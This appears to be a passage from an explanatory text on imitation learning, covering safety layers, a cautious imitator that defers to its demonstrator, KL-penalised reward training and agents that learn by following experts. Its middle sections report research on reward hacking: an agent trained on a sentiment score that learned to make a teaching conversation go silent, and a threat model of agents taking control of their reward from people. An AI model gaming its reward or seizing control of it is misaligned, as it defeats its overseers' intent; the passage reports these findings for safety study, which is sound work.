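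Designers can supply knowledge that the demonstrations lack. Geiger and Straehle (2022), in *Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning*, added a safety layer to an imitator that learned from recordings of real drivers. The layer checks whether an action would still leave a fallback manoeuvre possible in the worst case, and replaces unsafe actions with safe ones.

Geiger and Straehle's analysis favours training the imitator with the safety layer already in place, because the imitation error then grows in proportion to the length of the task. If designers add the layer only after training, the error can grow with the square of the length, presumably because the layer's corrections put the imitator in situations it never trained for. In either case, someone has to understand the danger well enough to build the layer.

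### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an imitator that asks the demonstrator instead. It can work in environments that never restart. An imitator that answers a company's clients by email, for instance, can't begin a relationship again after offending someone. It starts with a list of models, each of which describes one way the demonstrator might choose actions:

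1. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator updates the probability of each model.
2. It keeps only the most probable models. A model stays if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the more probable ones, where α is a small number that the designers set.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability. These usually add up to less than 100%, and with the remaining probability it lets the demonstrator choose.

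Suppose a car is approaching a level crossing and the imitator has two plausible models of the driver:

| | Brake | Swerve | Accelerate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 (70% likely) | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 (30% likely) | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| An imitator that averages the models | 74% | 20% | 6% | 0% |
| An imitator that uses the lowest probabilities | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% |

If Model 1 is correct, the driver would never accelerate here, but an imitator that averages the models does so 6% of the time. The cautious imitator never accelerates here. As long as it keeps the correct model, it will not do anything the demonstrator would never do. The chance that it always keeps the correct model is at least 1 − α/w, where w is the probability the imitator initially gave that model, so the designers have to set α well below w without knowing w.

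The guarantee is weaker for actions the demonstrator rarely takes. In the example, the car swerves 24% of the time instead of 20%, because it swerves 20% of the time on its own and another 4% when the imitator defers to the driver, who then swerves. Such small excesses can add up over many steps. Cohen and colleagues proved that as an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the imitator approaches zero, but only slowly.

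The imitator was tested in a simulation in which the demonstrator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. A restaurant could have up to four features, such as a Michelin star, and each client wanted each feature in a third, two-thirds or all of the recommendations. This gave 531,441 possible models. A client left if the recommendations clearly stopped matching these preferences.

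Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked the demonstrator for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client left. While it was still plausible that a client always wanted a restaurant with a Michelin star, the lowest probability of recommending one without a star was zero, so the imitator could not make that mistake by itself.

The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. One caps the sum, over all steps, of the cube of the imitator's chance of asking, so the imitator must ask less and less often. But with this simulation's settings and every model equally likely at the start, the cap is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The limit on rare events over 1,000 steps would be informative only if the demonstrator's own chance of causing the event were less than one in a number with more than a quintillion digits.

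The proofs also assume that the correct model is on the list, which is unlikely if the demonstrator is a person. The results about events require the world to respond to an action the same way no matter who chose it. A client who is ruder to a machine than to a human travel agent would break this assumption.

### Staying close to an imitator while seeking rewards

An imitator can't be expected to do much better than its demonstrator, which is why Cohen and Hutter preferred their pessimistic agent. Developers who want better performance often start with an imitator and then train it to earn rewards. Because the rewards may not capture exactly what they want, they also penalise the agent for behaving differently from the original imitator. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) states that all the leading language models of the time worked this way. It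 argues that such a penalty may fail to prevent behaviour that the demonstrator would always avoid.

The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a) ÷ q(a)) over all actions a

Here p(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, and q(a) is the imitator's. If the agent is certain to take action a, the divergence is ln(1/q(a)) nats. For the action that the demonstrator avoided 10,000 times, q(a) is one in 10,002, so the divergence is only about 9.2 nats. If the demonstrator would never take that action, the agent's divergence from the demonstrator is infinite, even though its divergence from the imitator is small.

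Training for reward can make such rare behaviour common. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a derivation of the best policy for an agent that pays a penalty of β for each nat:

agent's probability of an action ∝ imitator's probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

The agent chooses actions by the softmax rule from earlier sections, with each action also weighted by how likely the imitator is to take it. Suppose the imitator would take an action once in a million times, and that action earns one more point of reward than any other. The agent takes it about 2% of the time when β is 0.1 and 99.8% of the time when β is 0.05.

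Cohen and colleagues proved a more general result for an idealised imitator that considers every model a computer could run and gives shorter programs more weight. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any model that has predicted the demonstrator well, and a simple event that has never happened.
2. Another program makes the same predictions until the event happens, but afterwards predicts whatever actions would earn nearly the maximum reward.
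3. This second program is longer only because it has to describe the event, the reward and a way of finding a good plan. If that takes 100 extra bits, it starts with 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the first program's weight. No data from before the event can reduce this fraction, because both programs have predicted the same things.
4. Once the event happens, the agent can seek reward permanently for a total of about 69 nats, however long it continues.

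A longer record of the demonstrator hardly helps, because the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex only extremely slowly as the record grows. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous amounts of data. They are most concerned about agents that could get the maximum reward by taking control of the reward away from people.

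### The teacher that stopped talking

No real imitator works like the one in the proof, so Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. They used one copy as a student and trained an agent to play the teacher. The agent earned more reward when another program rated the student's replies more positive. Its KL divergence from the original model over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit of either 10 or 20 nats.

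With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies too, which the program scored as neutral, each worth half the maximum reward. The teacher used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence, and continuing it required little more. It also left fewer blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher kept the conversation silent only some of the time.

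A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model would do about once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent when a student said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent had moved further from the people who wrote the training data than from the original model that imitated them.

Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agent was silent for a larger share of its turns, although its average divergence per word was smaller. Developers who limit divergence per word may therefore underestimate how far an agent can depart from the original.

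The experiment had only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because the agent had learned too little. It supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that an imitator has not ruled out. It did not test the claim that strategies for earning nearly the maximum reward are usually simple, and its outcome, a silent teacher, was far less serious than a catastrophe.

Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the divergence from the cautious imitator of 2021 instead. That imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, as long as the correct model is among those it keeps. If an agent's divergence from the cautious imitator stays within a certain limit, its divergence from the demonstrator therefore does too. In the level-crossing example, accelerating would carry an infinite penalty. But sometimes no action would meet the limit, and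 the agent would have to ask for help. Nobody yet knew how to build a practical version of this imitator for language models, either.

### Agents that learn to follow an expert

An agent can also learn from an expert that shares its environment but is not trying to teach. Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid world with three identical-looking goals, which agents had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. An agent gained a point for the first goal it visited and for each later one in the right order, and lost 1.5 points for each one out of order. Agents that trained alone learned to visit one goal and stop. As the costly information hypothesis would predict, agents did not learn to rely on experts when mistakes carried no penalty.

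Ordinary reinforcement learning failed even with experts present, because an agent that learns only from rewards learns nothing by watching an expert unless it is rewarded itself. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained agents to predict what they would see next, which required them to predict, to some extent, where the experts would go. The successful learners waited while an expert risked penalties to work out the order, then followed the expert. Most of these learners eventually outscored the experts, though some training runs failed completely.

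The agents' training determined whether they could manage without an expert. In the run that Ndousse and colleagues describe in detail, an agent that always trained with experts initially did well both with them and alone. After about 500,000 episodes, it had become dependent on them and stopped exploring when alone. A copy that switched to training alone 75% of the time continued to do well in both settings, and did better alone than agents that had never trained with an expert. All these agents had to lose many points before they learned to let others take the risks, so agents facing lethal options would need to learn this somewhere safer, such as a simulation.

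Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, developed the idea further at Google DeepMind, using a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles. During training the expert appeared and disappeared at random, so an agent could score well only by remembering what it had seen. They measured how much an agent gained from the expert by the formula

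CT = ½ × (A_full − A_solo) ÷ E + ½ × (A_half − A_solo) ÷ E

E is the expert's score. The other terms are the agent's scores when the expert is present throughout, for the first half only, or not at all. An agent that follows perfectly but forgets at once scores 0.75 on the metric, because it earns nothing after the expert leaves halfway through. One that follows and remembers perfectly scores 1. An agent that does equally well with or without the expert scores 0, so a low score can mean either that it cannot learn from the expert or that it no longer needs to.

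In a simple world, the agent first learned to follow the expert, then to remember, and finally to work out the order by itself through trial and error, after which it scored higher than the expert. Agents that trained without an expert never reached this last stage. In more varied worlds, the researchers kept making the tasks harder as the agent improved, so it continued to learn from others.

An earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), gives more detail on what happened when the expert left. The best agent scored 0.85 on new four-goal tasks in empty worlds, where the expert replayed a person's recorded movements. Each task had two equally good routes, one the reverse of the other, and the agent consistently took the one it had seen, even after the expert had gone. The great tit researchers used their sliding doors for the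 same kind of check.

The agent continued to do well for several times the length of the demonstration, although it had never trained on episodes that long. Agents that had always trained with the expert present did badly as soon as it left. But in worlds with rougher ground and more obstacles than any in training, even the best agent did not remember the route afterwards, though it had followed the expert almost perfectly. An agent that forgets the route and guesses the order of five goals will be right only one time in 12.
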